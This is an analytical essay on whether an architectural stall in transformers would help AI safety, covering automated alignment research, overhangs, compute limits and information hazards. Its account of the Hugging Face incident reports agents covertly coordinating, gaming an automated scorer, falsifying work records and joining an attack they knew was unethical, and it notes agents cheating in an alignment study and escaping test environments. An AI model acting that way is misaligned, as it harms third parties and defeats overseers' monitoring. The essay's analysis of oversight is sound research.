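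In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After 60 hours it had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. However, the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was working to improve results on the same kind of audit that produced the score. The experiment gives some reason to hope that each generation of models can help align the next, but it covers only the ten chosen problems.

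### Work that nobody can easily check

The August study deals with failures that researchers already know how to measure. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that the most important alignment work lacks such measures. Someone has to judge from tests and weaker models whether a new system is safe, because nobody can release a potentially catastrophic system to find out. They think AI systems doing this research could produce convincing but badly mistaken safety assessments without intending to deceive.

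Training rewards AI systems for work that human reviewers approve of, so the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones reviewers miss. AI systems that do research and share the same training may also make the same mistakes. Suppose ten safety tests each have a 10% chance of passing a dangerous model. The chance that all ten pass it is one in ten billion if their errors are independent, but one in ten if they all share the same flaw.

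If errors go undetected, s in the pace model includes work that adds nothing to safety. If the errors lead a company to release a dangerous system, the work does harm. More time helps only if people use some of it to check what the AI researchers produced.

Readable reasoning makes that checking easier. The August study's monitors read the agents' chains of thought and found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those cases, an agent resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning, but warns that future models may not. Removing the limit on hidden computation might leave safety researchers with less usable help if it gave them a stronger assistant whose work they couldn't trust.

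Automation also speeds up capabilities research. If it triples the speed of both capabilities and safety research, researchers do as much safety work before AI reaches each level of capability as they would have without automation, but in a third of the time. If it triples the speed of capabilities research and only doubles that of safety research, they do a third less safety work. In both cases, laws and international agreements, which automation barely speeds up, get only a third of the time. Chen and colleagues expect some such imbalance. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each test was short, but some failures may appear only when a model works by itself for days, so testing for them would take longer.

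### The safety tax

These totals don't measure how much safety work is enough. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt uses the term "safety tax" for the investment needed to make AI systems safe, and treats the amount as varying with capability. A developer that invests enough at one level of capability can therefore fail to invest enough at the next.

Suppose systems below level 3 are harmless, and from level 3 on the tax at level c is c² units of safety work, which is 9 units at level 3 and 16 at level 4. If s(c) = c and capabilities rise one level a year, researchers have done only 4.5 units by level 3 and 8 by level 4, half of what they need. If capabilities rise half as fast, researchers have done exactly 9 and 16 units by those levels, but reaching level 4 takes eight years instead of four.

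Now suppose that models become good enough at level 3 to double the speed of safety research, to 6 units a year. A nine-month stall at that level makes up the missing 4.5 units. Capabilities can then return to one level a year, and researchers will have done the full 16 units by level 4. Automation has cut the necessary delay from four years to nine months, and all of it now comes when models are first both dangerous and useful for safety research.

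That saving disappears if developers use the same models to speed up capabilities. If capabilities also rise twice as fast after the stall, researchers will have done only 12.5 of the 16 units when capabilities reach level 4. Carlsmith points out that even when AI systems do most of the alignment work, it matters how much time they have.

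## Whether a stalled architecture would give way to a safer or a riskier one

The pace model assumes that safety research on today's AI systems will still apply to the dangerous systems that come later. A slowdown helps only to the extent that this is true. If transformers stall, developers will put more effort into other designs, and some of what researchers know about transformers may be useless for the replacement.

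Suppose transformers rise one level a year to level 2 and then stall, and a new design is useless until year 8, when it jumps straight to level 4. With s(c) = c, researchers do 2 units of safety work in the first two years and 2 units a year after that, for a total of 14 by year 8, all on transformers. If a share t of that work applies to the new design, they have 14t useful units. Without the stall, transformers would have reached level 4 in year 4 with 8 units done, so the stall helps only if t is above about 57%.

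Suppose instead that the new design overtakes transformers in year 4 and climbs steadily to level 4 over the next four years. Researchers do 6 units of work on transformers and then 12 on the new design, so the useful total is 12 + 6t, and the stall helps even if nothing carries over (t = 0). Whether a stall helps depends on how suddenly a successor would arrive, how much it would resemble a transformer, and whether it would be harder to make safe.

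### Christiano's case for language-model agents

Paul Christiano thinks today's design may be an unusually safe one to build on. He wrote *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) at the request of ARC Evals, now METR. It discusses language-model agents, such as the early example AutoGPT. These programs give a language model a goal, prompt it for the next step, carry out that step with tools such as a web browser, and return the result to the model. Each part of such an agent does a task people can understand, and the parts exchange text people can read.

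At every step, the model relies on its guesses about what a person would do or approve of, so nobody has to turn the goal into a number for the system to maximise. This should help to avoid reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. Christiano wrote that agents could apparently reach human-level usefulness before any serious reward hacking appeared.

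A well-organised agent can also do with a weak model what would otherwise take a strong one. Christiano expects that when training optimises a model as a whole, a more complex model is more likely to deceive its developers. Dividing the work among simpler parts lowers that risk and gives overseers more places to inspect the work and intervene. He concludes that, at any given level of capability, we are safer when more of it comes from agents and less from larger models.

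If Christiano is right, removing the limits of language-model agents could be better than letting a stall push developers towards a less readable design. He is ambivalent because better agents would also attract more investment in AI generally, but he tentatively guesses that the net effect is positive. He still strongly discourages people from speeding up agents for the sake of safety, because capabilities researchers will look for the same improvements anyway.

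His argument also supports only some repairs. Suppose an agent loses track of month-long projects. Its developer could give it better notes and divide each project into smaller tasks, which would keep the steps readable. The developer could instead train the model on whole projects and reward it for the final score, which would bring back the measurable goal, or let it compute for longer without writing anything, which would hide the steps. Developers have relied heavily on training with scored tasks since 2023, so the agents of 2026 differ from the ones Christiano described, even though they still write in words.

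### The evidence from the Hugging Face attack

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes in detail how such agents can now behave. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill with an automated scorer. To pass, an agent had to exploit a particular weakness in a program and retrieve a piece of data as proof. Many of the tasks were accidentally impossible. A participant in LessWrong's discussion of the investigation cites METR's estimate that nobody could have exploited 30–40% of the target programs in the intended way.

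The agents found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 of them sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked so they could get passing marks on impossible tasks. They wrongly expected the scorer to check the records of their work for cheating, and they looked for ways to falsify those records. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained faked results, all of them small tests.

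This is serious reward hacking by any ordinary definition. Agents had already beaten human researchers at proposing methods in Anthropic's alignment study, but this is limited evidence that human-level usefulness came first, because the study covered a few well-measured problems and Christiano seems to have meant something much broader. He had also written that even the language models of 2023 would avoid a plan people would consider unacceptable. METR counted 533 agents already using the message board when the attack began, and over 90% of them quickly joined in, although agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical.

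The behaviour doesn't seem confined to one company. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, Anthropic has reported agents that escaped their test environments to cheat, and METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies.

Christiano's claim about readability held up better. OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' chains of thought. In them, agents wrote openly about fooling the scorer, with little sign of trying to disguise their reasoning. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of computing, but still had to leave much of the reading to AI systems that they describe as often unreliable. The agents had also set up their message board themselves, whereas Christiano's argument relies on interfaces that people design. An overseer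 who understands every step of one agent may still miss what hundreds of agents are doing together.

None of this shows that another architecture would be safer. METR did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour, and any system that has learned to pursue high scores would have an incentive to cheat on impossible tasks with an automated scorer. A different design trained in the same way might have cheated too. If it had reasoned silently, the investigators would have had its messages and actions but no record of why it acted. The attack is strong evidence that language-model agents are not safe, but much weaker evidence that they are no safer than the alternatives.

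### Byrnes on brain-like AI

Christiano's comparison assumes that people can choose to stay with language models. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, expects a different design to replace them whatever anyone prefers. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that language models will never be able to found and run a large company without human help, however much developers scale or train them. Since humans can do this, some algorithm must be able to. He thinks the main such algorithm is in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he describes as a more or less uniform learning system repeated about 100 million times. The instructions for the whole brain fit in the human genome, and people used this same brain design to invent farming, science and rockets.

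Byrnes calls a machine that works on these principles brain-like AGI, and guesses that it will arrive in 5 to 25 years. He expects it to need very little computing power, perhaps a thousandth of what developers used to train language models in 2022. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, so a thousandth of that is 2 × 10²². A commenter on Byrnes's essay estimates that 3 × 10²³ operations cost about $200,000. At that rate, training a brain-like AGI would cost about $13,000.

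Byrnes also expects brain-like AI to arrive abruptly. A language model becomes useful early because it imitates human text, but he thinks imitation also keeps it near the level of existing human knowledge. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned board games by playing against itself. It would look unimpressive next to language models until it could do things they can't, and by then its developers would have solved nearly all the hard problems. Byrnes guesses that going from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research and at most about two calendar years. By his account, *AI 2027* puts the research needed for the same progress at millions of person-years.

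This is close to the case in the example where researchers have 14t useful units and no time to study the new design. Byrnes doubts that AI systems of the new kind could help much with alignment beforehand, because any good enough to help would already be good enough to invent superintelligence, which he expects to be easier. Governments would also have trouble stopping such systems from being built, because tens of thousands of groups worldwide could afford to train them.

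Byrnes wants AGI to come later, but he doubts opposition to language models will delay it. Researchers trying to replace language models can present their work as an answer to the same complaints, and he says almost everyone he can think of in that field already describes it in language that sounds like safety. If he is right, people who welcome a transformer stall may be helping the research he considers most dangerous.

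### Would the successor arrive so suddenly?

Ryan Greenblatt, replying to Byrnes, argues that a weaker version of any new design will come first. Developers will probably combine it with language models, and it will first become useful when somebody runs it inefficiently on a large number of chips. Greenblatt expects a system trained on a large cluster to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming computer. He notes that the core of a modern language model would fit in a 30-page guide, yet took many years of research to develop. He estimates that even AlphaZero would have needed 30 to 300 times as much computing power to reach a strongly superhuman level as to reach a skilled human level.

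Another participant points out that evolution works by small changes, so each component of the brain's algorithm must have been useful by itself. Engineers who discovered the components one at a time might therefore get gradually better systems. Byrnes answers that a component can be useful to an animal without giving a machine any ability that language models lack. Someone else compares the problem to copying a modern steam engine piece by piece, since the copy may not run until the last piece is in place.

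Past experience favours Greenblatt. Transformers took years to show most of their advantage over LSTMs, and one of Byrnes's critics observes that several newer architectures have matched transformers without clearly beating them. But no past architecture worked the way Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to work, so this record can't rule out his scenario. By his own account, his estimates of computing power and research time are also guesses. A slowdown planned on the assumption that he is wrong should at least leave some researchers working on designs unlike the transformer.

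Whether a successor would be safer or riskier depends largely on how much it differs from today's language models. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* compares AI designs to a family tree, with neural networks in the 1950s, modern deep learning around 2010, the transformer in 2017 and written reasoning in 2024. A successor would probably branch off at some point along this line and share everything before that point with language models. The essay argues that AGI will very likely use neural networks, since the human brain is one, and will probably use deep learning as well. On this view, a successor could abandon written reasoning and still share much with today's models.

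### BDH-CQ

*BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes a small rival model from the company Pathway. It has 150 million parameters and solves visual puzzles without writing out any reasoning. The puzzles come from ARC-AGI-1, a test in which each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The model has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

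BDH-CQ takes in the example pairs one at a time and updates a memory, S, after each. It then works on the new grid by repeatedly revising a set of internal numbers, H. If Dₜ is the example at position t and there are K examples, the two stages are

Sₜ = U(Sₜ₋₁, Dₜ)

Hᵣ₊₁ = F(Hᵣ, S_K).

The model learned the functions U and F in training, and they stay fixed while it solves a puzzle. After the last revision, the model converts H into an answer. People can read the examples and the answer but nothing in between.

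BDH-CQ solved 118 of the 400 public puzzles (29.5%) with two attempts allowed. Engdahl and colleagues put the cost at $0.0007 per puzzle, about an eleventh of what they calculate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on its low setting, which scored 34.2%. They also report $0.0027 per puzzle elsewhere in the paper for a run with the same score, which would be about a third of Luna's cost.

The result shows that a small model can learn an unfamiliar visual rule from examples and apply it with little compute and no chain of thought, but not that the design can replace transformers. Pathway trained the model only on ARC-style puzzles, so the model has demonstrated no ability to use language, write software or carry out a long project. Many other models score far higher on the same test. Engdahl and colleagues say that early experiments with up to 600 billion parameters followed scaling laws like the transformer's,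 but they publish no data from them.

Outsiders can't easily check the design, because Pathway keeps the exact update rules and training recipe secret. The two people who audited the score co-wrote the paper and had no access to the model's parameters. Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* quotes Łukasz Kaiser, a co-inventor of the transformer, as saying that he replicated the result. His account supports the score, but not the claims about larger models.

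Both Byrnes and Greenblatt could fit BDH-CQ into their accounts. Pathway has published a weak early version and plans to scale it to far more parameters, which is the gradual course Greenblatt expects. But Byrnes also expects the dangerous design to spend years as a niche curiosity that does worse than language models. If an early version stays weak, we can infer little about how quickly a later one would improve.

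### Which safety methods would carry over

Behavioural tests should carry over best, because they require only inputs and outputs. The BDH-CQ team made new puzzles in which the model had to sort coloured bars by length. After seeing examples with two to four bars, it sorted five bars almost perfectly but solved only 1 of 24 puzzles with eight. On another 24 eight-bar puzzles, it solved none when given only examples with fewer bars, and 13 when one eight-bar example was added.

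That experiment also shows how quickly a test result can become out of date, since one extra example gave the model an ability that an evaluator would have recorded as missing. Language models learn from examples in their prompts too, but Byrnes expects brain-like AI to keep learning permanently, so it could lack an ability during a safety test and acquire it later. Evaluators would have to repeat their tests throughout the system's life. They would also need to test a version before it became dangerous, which might not be possible if the system arrived abruptly.

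Researchers use interpretability tools to study a model's internal numbers. How useful a tool would be on a new architecture depends on how closely it is tied to the transformer. Researchers can train a probe on almost any neural network, but a probe trained on one model won't work on a model that represents things differently. They could therefore keep the general method but would have to redo most of the work behind their findings. Tools that translate internal numbers into words wouldn't work on a model like BDH-CQ, which has learned only about grids. Pathway's secrecy about the design would be an obstacle even where the tools could work.

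Monitoring of written reasoning is the method most at risk. It would partly survive a move to transformers with a few loops, but it can't work on BDH-CQ, which writes no reasoning. Engdahl and colleagues suggest that later versions could write out some steps when people need to communicate with the model or verify its work. But such a model wouldn't need the text to think, and that need is what makes today's chains of thought informative to overseers. Overseers could still monitor what the system does, as they do with language-model agents, but the agents in the Hugging Face attack had learned to fake some of the records that such monitoring relies on.

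Training methods are harder to classify. A developer can reward good answers and penalise bad ones in any network that learns from feedback, but a language model has already absorbed human concepts and habits from an enormous amount of text before this training begins. Christiano's argument relies on that starting point, which lets a model guess which steps a person would approve of. Byrnes expects brain-like AI to learn from people without imitating them, much as a person who hears a puzzling remark asks what it means instead of repeating it. The same rewards might then give such an AI very different motives from a language model's.

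Greenblatt expects developers to add imitation of human data to any new design, because imitation would give them useful results sooner. Byrnes thinks it would hold such a system back. If Greenblatt is right, commercial pressure would help preserve imitation as the starting point that current training methods depend on. The methods from Anthropic's alignment study carried over to larger language models, but that is little evidence of whether they would work on a system that had never learned to imitate people.

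Some rules would also transfer badly because they rely on governments monitoring large data centres. This monitoring can find the developers of today's leading models, but it would miss a brain-like system that someone could train for $13,000. Greenblatt expects brain-like systems to first become useful on large clusters, where governments could still find them.

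## Whether a slowdown now is repaid by faster progress later

If a stall in transformers ends with a design that still needs large clusters, as Greenblatt expects, companies will be able to use the clusters they built during the stall. AI could then advance much faster than before and make up some or all of the delay. This unused potential is usually called an overhang. Jeffrey Heninger, in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), defines it as the gap between what AI can do because of a pause and what it could have done without one.

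### How an overhang builds up

While an architectural limit slows progress in AI models, chip companies keep making faster chips, new data centres open, universities train more researchers, and investors may keep funding all of it. The extra computing power does little to improve models limited by their design. But when somebody finds a remedy, developers can combine it with all the resources they have accumulated.

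Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the leading AI supercomputers grew about 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025. If that growth continued through a three-year stall, the leading machine at the end would have about 16 times (2.5³) the computing power of the one at the start.

A model trained on the new machine would be less than 16 times as capable. Using 16 times the computing power reduces the reducible part of a model's loss by only about 23% under the formula that Gundlach and colleagues fitted, or about 35% under the exponent that Hoffmann and others found. The gain may also come slowly, since developers needed years to get most of the transformer's advantage and might need as long with a new design.

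The overhang would also be smaller if the stall discouraged investors. If spending stayed flat for three years, hardware improvements of about 1.5-fold a year would give developers about 3.4 times the computing power instead of 16 times.

The size of the jump determines whether the stall helps safety research. Suppose capabilities normally rise one level a year but stall at level 2 for three years. When the stall ends, they jump by some number of levels and then continue at the old pace. If safety research goes as fast as the level of the models, as in the pace model's main example, the results are:

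| Case | Year AI reaches level 5 | Safety work by then |
|---|---|---|
| No stall | 5 | 12.5 units |
| Stall, no jump | 8 | 18.5 units |
| Stall, jump of one level | 7 | 16 units |
| Stall, jump of two levels | 6 | 12.5 units |
| Stall, jump of three levels | 5 | 8 units |

After a three-level jump, AI reaches level 5 as early as it would have without the stall, but researchers have spent three years with level-2 models instead of models between levels 2 and 5. A central question in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* is how much better steady progress is than a delay followed by a sudden jump. In this example, steady progress yields about 56% more safety work. A sudden jump would also give the public less time to get used to each new level before the next arrived.

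### Christiano's accounting

In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Christiano guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better language-model agents would slow later progress by half a day, because developers would already have made some of the easy improvements. He considered estimates from 0 to 0.9 days reasonable. He also guessed that an extra day once AI systems are very powerful is worth about twice as much as one now, because by then many more people would be working on the risks and they could study systems more like the dangerous ones.

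Let r be the number of days returned later, and v the value of each of those days compared with a day now. Speeding up by one day costs one present day and returns r days worth v each, so

value of speeding up by one day = r × v − 1.

With a slowdown, we gain a day now and lose r days later. If each later day is worth v times as much as a day now, the net value is 1 − r × v. The gain and the loss are equal when r × v = 1.

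| Days returned (r) | Value of a later day (v) | r × v | Speeding up by one day | Slowing down by one day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2 | −1 | −2 | +2 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | +1 | −1 |

The last two columns are in present days. Christiano's own guesses make a slowdown worth exactly zero, but other values he considers reasonable can make it worth anything from a full day gained to most of a day lost. He expects v to be much higher for government policy. He thought an extra day for policy work in 2023 was worth far more than two days a few years earlier, and he expected the value of a day to double several more times.

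The same rule applies to the example with levels. When the jump recovers two of the three lost levels, two thirds of the delay disappears, so r is 2/3. The researchers would have averaged 3 units of work a year between levels 2 and 4, compared with 2 units a year during the stall, so v is 1.5. The product of r and v is 1, so the total stays at 12.5 units.

### Which improvements give time back

Christiano expects r to be highest in areas with little investment. He worried that companies might be spending billions of dollars on larger language models but only millions on the agents that use them. If so, a small extra investment in agents could greatly improve AI, and companies would make that investment as soon as the rewards were large enough. Working on agents earlier would use up the easy improvements while the underlying models were still weak.

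Buying chips can have a similar effect. If AI companies buy every available chip today, Christiano notes, they can train larger models next year. The next increase can't happen until the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes more chips, and the one after that requires new factories.

But not every kind of progress can give time back. If everything in AI moved forward by one day, dangerous systems would arrive exactly one day sooner, with no time given back. The average of r across all forms of progress is therefore zero, so if r is positive in some areas, it must be negative in others. Christiano thinks r is probably positive for software and is well below zero for improvements in the quantity and quality of computing power. A day gained in computing power would bring later progress forward by more than a day.

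This matters for architectural limits because removing one is mostly software work, and designs unlike the transformer still attract relatively little investment. If neglect of such designs caused a delay, developers could probably catch up quickly once they took an interest, whereas a delay caused by a chip shortage would be harder to make up.

Some people expect early gains to build momentum instead. A successful model brings in customers and investors, whose money pays for the next model. In that case r is negative, as in the first row of the table, and a slowdown gains more time than it first appears to. According to *Cruxes for overhang*, such feedback loops make a full catch-up after a pause less realistic. Christiano knows the objection but thinks that both theory and the previous ten years of AI strongly support the opposite view. He doesn't give the evidence in detail.

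Both could be partly right, because chips and untried ideas can accumulate during a stall, but investors and staff may leave if they see no results. A one-year stall might therefore create a large overhang, while a ten-year stall might result in old chips and a much smaller industry.

History offers little support for full catch-up. Heninger looked for overhangs in other technologies and concluded that there were none. A LessWrong commenter on the article later found a possible exception in naval tonnage from 1865 to 2011. The United States, and perhaps Italy, seemed to show an overhang between the world wars, when treaties limited warship building, but the other great powers did not. Past technologies are an imperfect guide, since few depended on an input that grew 2.5-fold a year, but they are a reason to doubt that r is close to 1.

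### Whether the 2023 guesses still apply

Christiano thought the effect of speeding up AI depended on when it happened. He believes the risk from AI would have been lower if a larger research community had trained GPT-4 in 2012 for $250 million, using more and worse computers. Developers would then have found it very hard to increase their spending further, and governments would have found progress easier to regulate. He thought speeding up AI in general was probably harmful by 2023, because society was investing much more in understanding and adapting to AI, and companies were already on course to scale up very quickly.

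His estimate of r for agents is probably too high for the same work done in late 2026. Agents are no longer neglected, so developers have already made many of the easy improvements he had in mind. The effect of today's enormous spending on r is less clear. If companies are close to the most they can afford, another burst of spending now leaves less room for growth later, which raises r. If they can still multiply their budgets several times, most of that growth will happen whatever anyone does today.

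AI now does part of the research, which changes both r and v. Suppose AI makes all research twice as fast. A missing improvement that would have taken developers ten days to find now takes five, so r falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Researchers also get twice as much safety work done in each later day, so v rises from 2 to 4. The product is still 1. Christiano says in a note that the two effects cancel out.

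They cancel only if AI speeds up capabilities and safety research equally. If it makes capabilities research three times as fast and safety research only twice as fast, r falls to about 0.17 and v rises to 4. The product is then about 0.67, so slowing down by one day now is worth a third of a day. Chen and colleagues expect an imbalance in this direction.

The value of v also depends on how close dangerous systems are. Christiano expected later days to be more valuable partly because researchers would be able to study real failures in the laboratory. Researchers already have some serious failures to study from the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so part of the increase he expected may have happened. If a day in late 2026 is worth as much as a later day, v is 1, and a slowdown gains time unless faster AI progress later makes up the whole delay. The argument for saving restraint for later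 therefore weakens as dangerous systems get closer. People who think those systems are still ten years away can reasonably keep using a higher v.

### The case for taking the time now

In her essay for AI Impacts, Katja Grace lists several reasons why fast AI progress might be safer. One is that faster progress now may just mean slower progress later, for example if funding for hardware grows by a certain amount each year. That would leave more time to study AI that is capable but not yet catastrophic. Grace considers this argument plausible but possibly wrong, and knows of no analysis that settles it.

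Her case for slowing down relies on things that happen with time whether or not AI improves. One extra year adds eight billion person-years, and only a tiny share of them has to go into useful work on the problem. Relations between countries change, and so does public opinion, as it did when the coronavirus spread in February 2020. A one-year delay might therefore win support for a longer one.

The example of February 2020 also partly supports Christiano. As Grace acknowledges, people may change their minds fastest when new evidence is arriving quickly, and a stalled technology produces less of it. A year in which AI visibly becomes more dangerous could do more for regulation than a quiet year. But governments need time to write laws and negotiate agreements, and they would have very little time if a sudden jump followed a quiet year.

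Grace also argues that people who haven't thought a question through should favour actions that look good under most assumptions. She counts slowing a dangerous technology as one of these actions, but not joining a race to build it. The table partly supports her, because speeding up now is worthwhile only when r and v are both fairly high. But it doesn't support slowing down regardless of the downsides, since Christiano's own central estimates give no gain.

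Another reply is that racing ahead wouldn't get rid of the overhang. *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that training a system can take far more hardware than running it, so once training ends, the developer can run many copies on the same chips. There is also much room for efficiency gains, since a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a human uses about as much as a large light bulb. This is a good answer to the hope that constant progress will prevent sudden jumps, but it doesn't refute the concern that a pause would make the eventual jump larger.

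### Brakes that governments can adjust

Much of the harm from an overhang comes from releasing all of it at once. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof therefore recommends restrictions that governments can tighten or loosen during a single pause. The essay uses the term "critical window" for the range of capabilities in which preparation is most useful, just before AI becomes seriously dangerous. A good slowdown would keep AI in that range for as long as people are doing useful work there.

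A six-month pause well before the window can leave people with less time inside it than if nobody had paused. Chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, so when it ends, developers can train much stronger models for the same money. This overhang makes capabilities rise faster than they would have without the pause, though they don't return all the way to the old trend. People lose time if the faster progress happens inside the window. A pause that ends long before AI reaches the window does less damage, because the overhang has time to run out.

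A slowdown has to continue through the critical window to add much time there. Since nobody can tell exactly where the window begins, felipecalerof suggests a limit on computing power that rises each year at a rate governments can change. They might slow AI as it approaches the window, pause for a while, and then let it advance slowly. Each increase in the limit would release part of the overhang, and would give researchers stronger models once they had learned most of what they could from the current ones.

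A large overhang also makes any limit harder to enforce. As chips and algorithms improve, more groups can afford to train a model that breaks the limit, and each of them would gain more by doing so. Carlsmith uses an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, he calculates, if the leading developer paused completely, a group with a tenth of its computing power could catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. He expects algorithms to improve more slowly during a real pause, because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, but adds that automated research could speed up their improvement.

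Carlsmith concludes that limits on computing power would probably have to become stricter as algorithms improved. If algorithms improve threefold in a year and the limit stays the same, developers can get as much from their chips as they would from three times as many with the old algorithms. A limit that rises every year serves a different purpose, since it lets capabilities advance even faster. Whether governments should raise or lower the limit therefore depends on how fast they want capabilities to advance.

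felipecalerof observes that developers are willing to pay a higher tax as models become more valuable, so a fixed tax slows them less each year and releases the overhang gradually. A fixed cap stays at the same level, but the overhang grows while it is in place. The essay proposes combining a cap on all the computing power a company uses for AI research with a tax below the cap that rises with use. The final training run takes only about a tenth of that computing power, so a limit on single training runs would leave most capabilities research unrestricted. The proposal includes such a limit only as a further precaution.

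Carlsmith also rejects one long pause followed by a return to the old race. He wants restrictions that apply again at each new level of capability, with standards developers can meet before moving on. He lists overhangs among the ways restraint could do harm. He thinks a large group of countries could hold back dangerous development for at least a few years by controlling computing power, but doubts they could do so for decades.

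Adjustable restrictions depend on the judgment of the officials who adjust them. These officials would have to recognise the critical window from uncertain evidence while companies pressed them to release an overhang that grew more valuable every month. A fixed schedule is less flexible but leaves less to argue about. Governments might do better with a schedule that raises the limit slowly by default and requires public evidence for any faster increase.

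### When nobody chooses the end

An unplanned stall has no such schedule. It ends when somebody finds a remedy, which could happen next month or in ten years, and the discoverer may be a single company that tells nobody. Safety researchers can't plan around the end date, and the first model with the remedy may be far more capable than any they have studied. A government that lifts a restriction can at least announce the date and allow a small increase first.

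On the other hand, nobody has to enforce an unplanned stall. Unlike a limit on computing power, which a company can secretly break, an unplanned stall lasts until someone finds a remedy. The overhang still gives companies more reason to look for one, because the first to find it could apply it to years of accumulated hardware.

A limit that developers keep on purpose can end even more suddenly, because they already know how to remove it. If Greenblatt is right about Astra, OpenAI could release much of that overhang just by increasing the looping. An agreement to limit looping would therefore need frequent checks. It could also raise the permitted depth in small steps, so overseers could test each step before allowing the next.

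Governments could use an unplanned stall to prepare for its end, for example by capping training runs at the computing power in use when the stall began. Companies would lose little during the stall, because larger runs would bring them little benefit. Once somebody found a remedy, governments could double the cap every year, so developers would need four years to bring the full 16-fold increase into use. The cap would work only if the new design needed large amounts of computing power, so it would not slow the brain-like systems that Byrnes expects, which would need little.

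## How research on limits can speed up capabilities

An unplanned stall ends when somebody finds a remedy. Researchers who study the limit to prepare for that day may bring it closer, even if they never propose a remedy. Explaining why models fail at a task, as Bai and colleagues did with multiplication, helps engineers know where to look for a fix. If someone also turns the failure into a test with a score, engineers can tell whether a change has helped. As people begin to talk about the test, a laboratory with dozens of problems to choose from can decide to assign a team to this one.

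AI agents have made tests for architectural limits more powerful. The agents in Anthropic's August 2026 alignment study could score each attempt and try again, and the same kind of search should work on any failure that can be scored easily and reliably. Once someone publishes a test for a limit, a laboratory can set hundreds of agents to work on overcoming that limit.

Most findings never get that far. The diagnosis may be wrong, the lab may already have tried the fix, or the fix may work for only one task, as the extra training target for multiplication did.

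### Information hazards

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The paper distinguishes several forms, including two that matter for architectural limits. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the code for a working remedy. An idea hazard comes from learning that something is possible, because a capable developer can then work out the details. For example, the first report that OpenAI had looped Astra's layers contained almost no technical detail, yet several experts expected other companies to copy the technique.

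An attention hazard can arise even when everybody already has access to the information. Someone looking for a way to do harm has countless options, so learning which are the most promising helps them. In Bostrom's example, a country that talks mainly about defending itself against viruses may lead its enemies to think that viruses would make good weapons. Safety researchers can make a similar mistake by ranking the weaknesses that keep AI from being dangerous. A laboratory can use that ranking to decide what to fix, and a better ranking helps it more.

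Bostrom thinks the best response to hazardous information is often to do nothing to restrict it, since information usually has large benefits and ignorance has dangers too. Trying to suppress information can also backfire. *Spycatcher*, which he calls a rather dull book, became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. A less conspicuous option is to put less effort into discovering the information. If a funder decides not to pay for a study of some limit, there are no findings to keep secret.

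### When a prediction of failure helps

Even the claim that a design will never reach general intelligence can help the people who use that design. Suppose the claim is true of transformers, but the laboratories don't believe it. They do 100 units of research a year, only 2 of them on unfamiliar designs, and finding a successor will take 40 units of that work, or 20 years. If a critic persuades them to raise the 2 units to 10, it will take 4 years. Real research doesn't speed up in proportion to effort, but moving people away from a design that can't succeed would still help them find the successor sooner.

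A claim that an architecture is limited speeds up AI progress only if it is true and the laboratories believe it. If they believe a false claim, they waste effort on other designs and progress slows. If they ignore the claim, nothing changes. LeCun and Marcus have argued publicly for years that language models lack something essential, but the laboratories have kept building larger ones, so they are evidently hard to persuade.

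If Byrnes's essays convinced AI companies that language models won't reach general intelligence, but didn't convince them that brain-like AI is dangerous, he would be helping research on brain-like AI, which he fears.

### The case for withholding

People who write about the limits of AI often defend publishing by saying that they are probably wrong or that hardly anyone will read them. Advocates of restraint reply that a post is worth writing only if it might be right and might change what somebody does. In that case a laboratory can also use it to advance capabilities, so the author has to weigh that harm.

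Writers also can't easily know in advance that a post will go unread. *A Bear Case*, Ruthenis's sceptical forecast of AI progress, had 352 points and 155 comments within six weeks of being published on the forum LessWrong in March 2025. A post that no human notices may still help a laboratory, because AI systems can search years of public writing for overlooked ideas.

Another defence is that the laboratories employ the best researchers and have already thought of everything. Advocates of restraint doubt this, because large organisations have limited attention and their researchers tend to follow the same fashions. They also point out that people who think the laboratories are making a terrible mistake must believe they understand something about AI that the laboratories don't, so they can't simply assume their own ideas about capabilities are worthless. This argument has some force, but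 someone can understand a danger without knowing how to build a better model.

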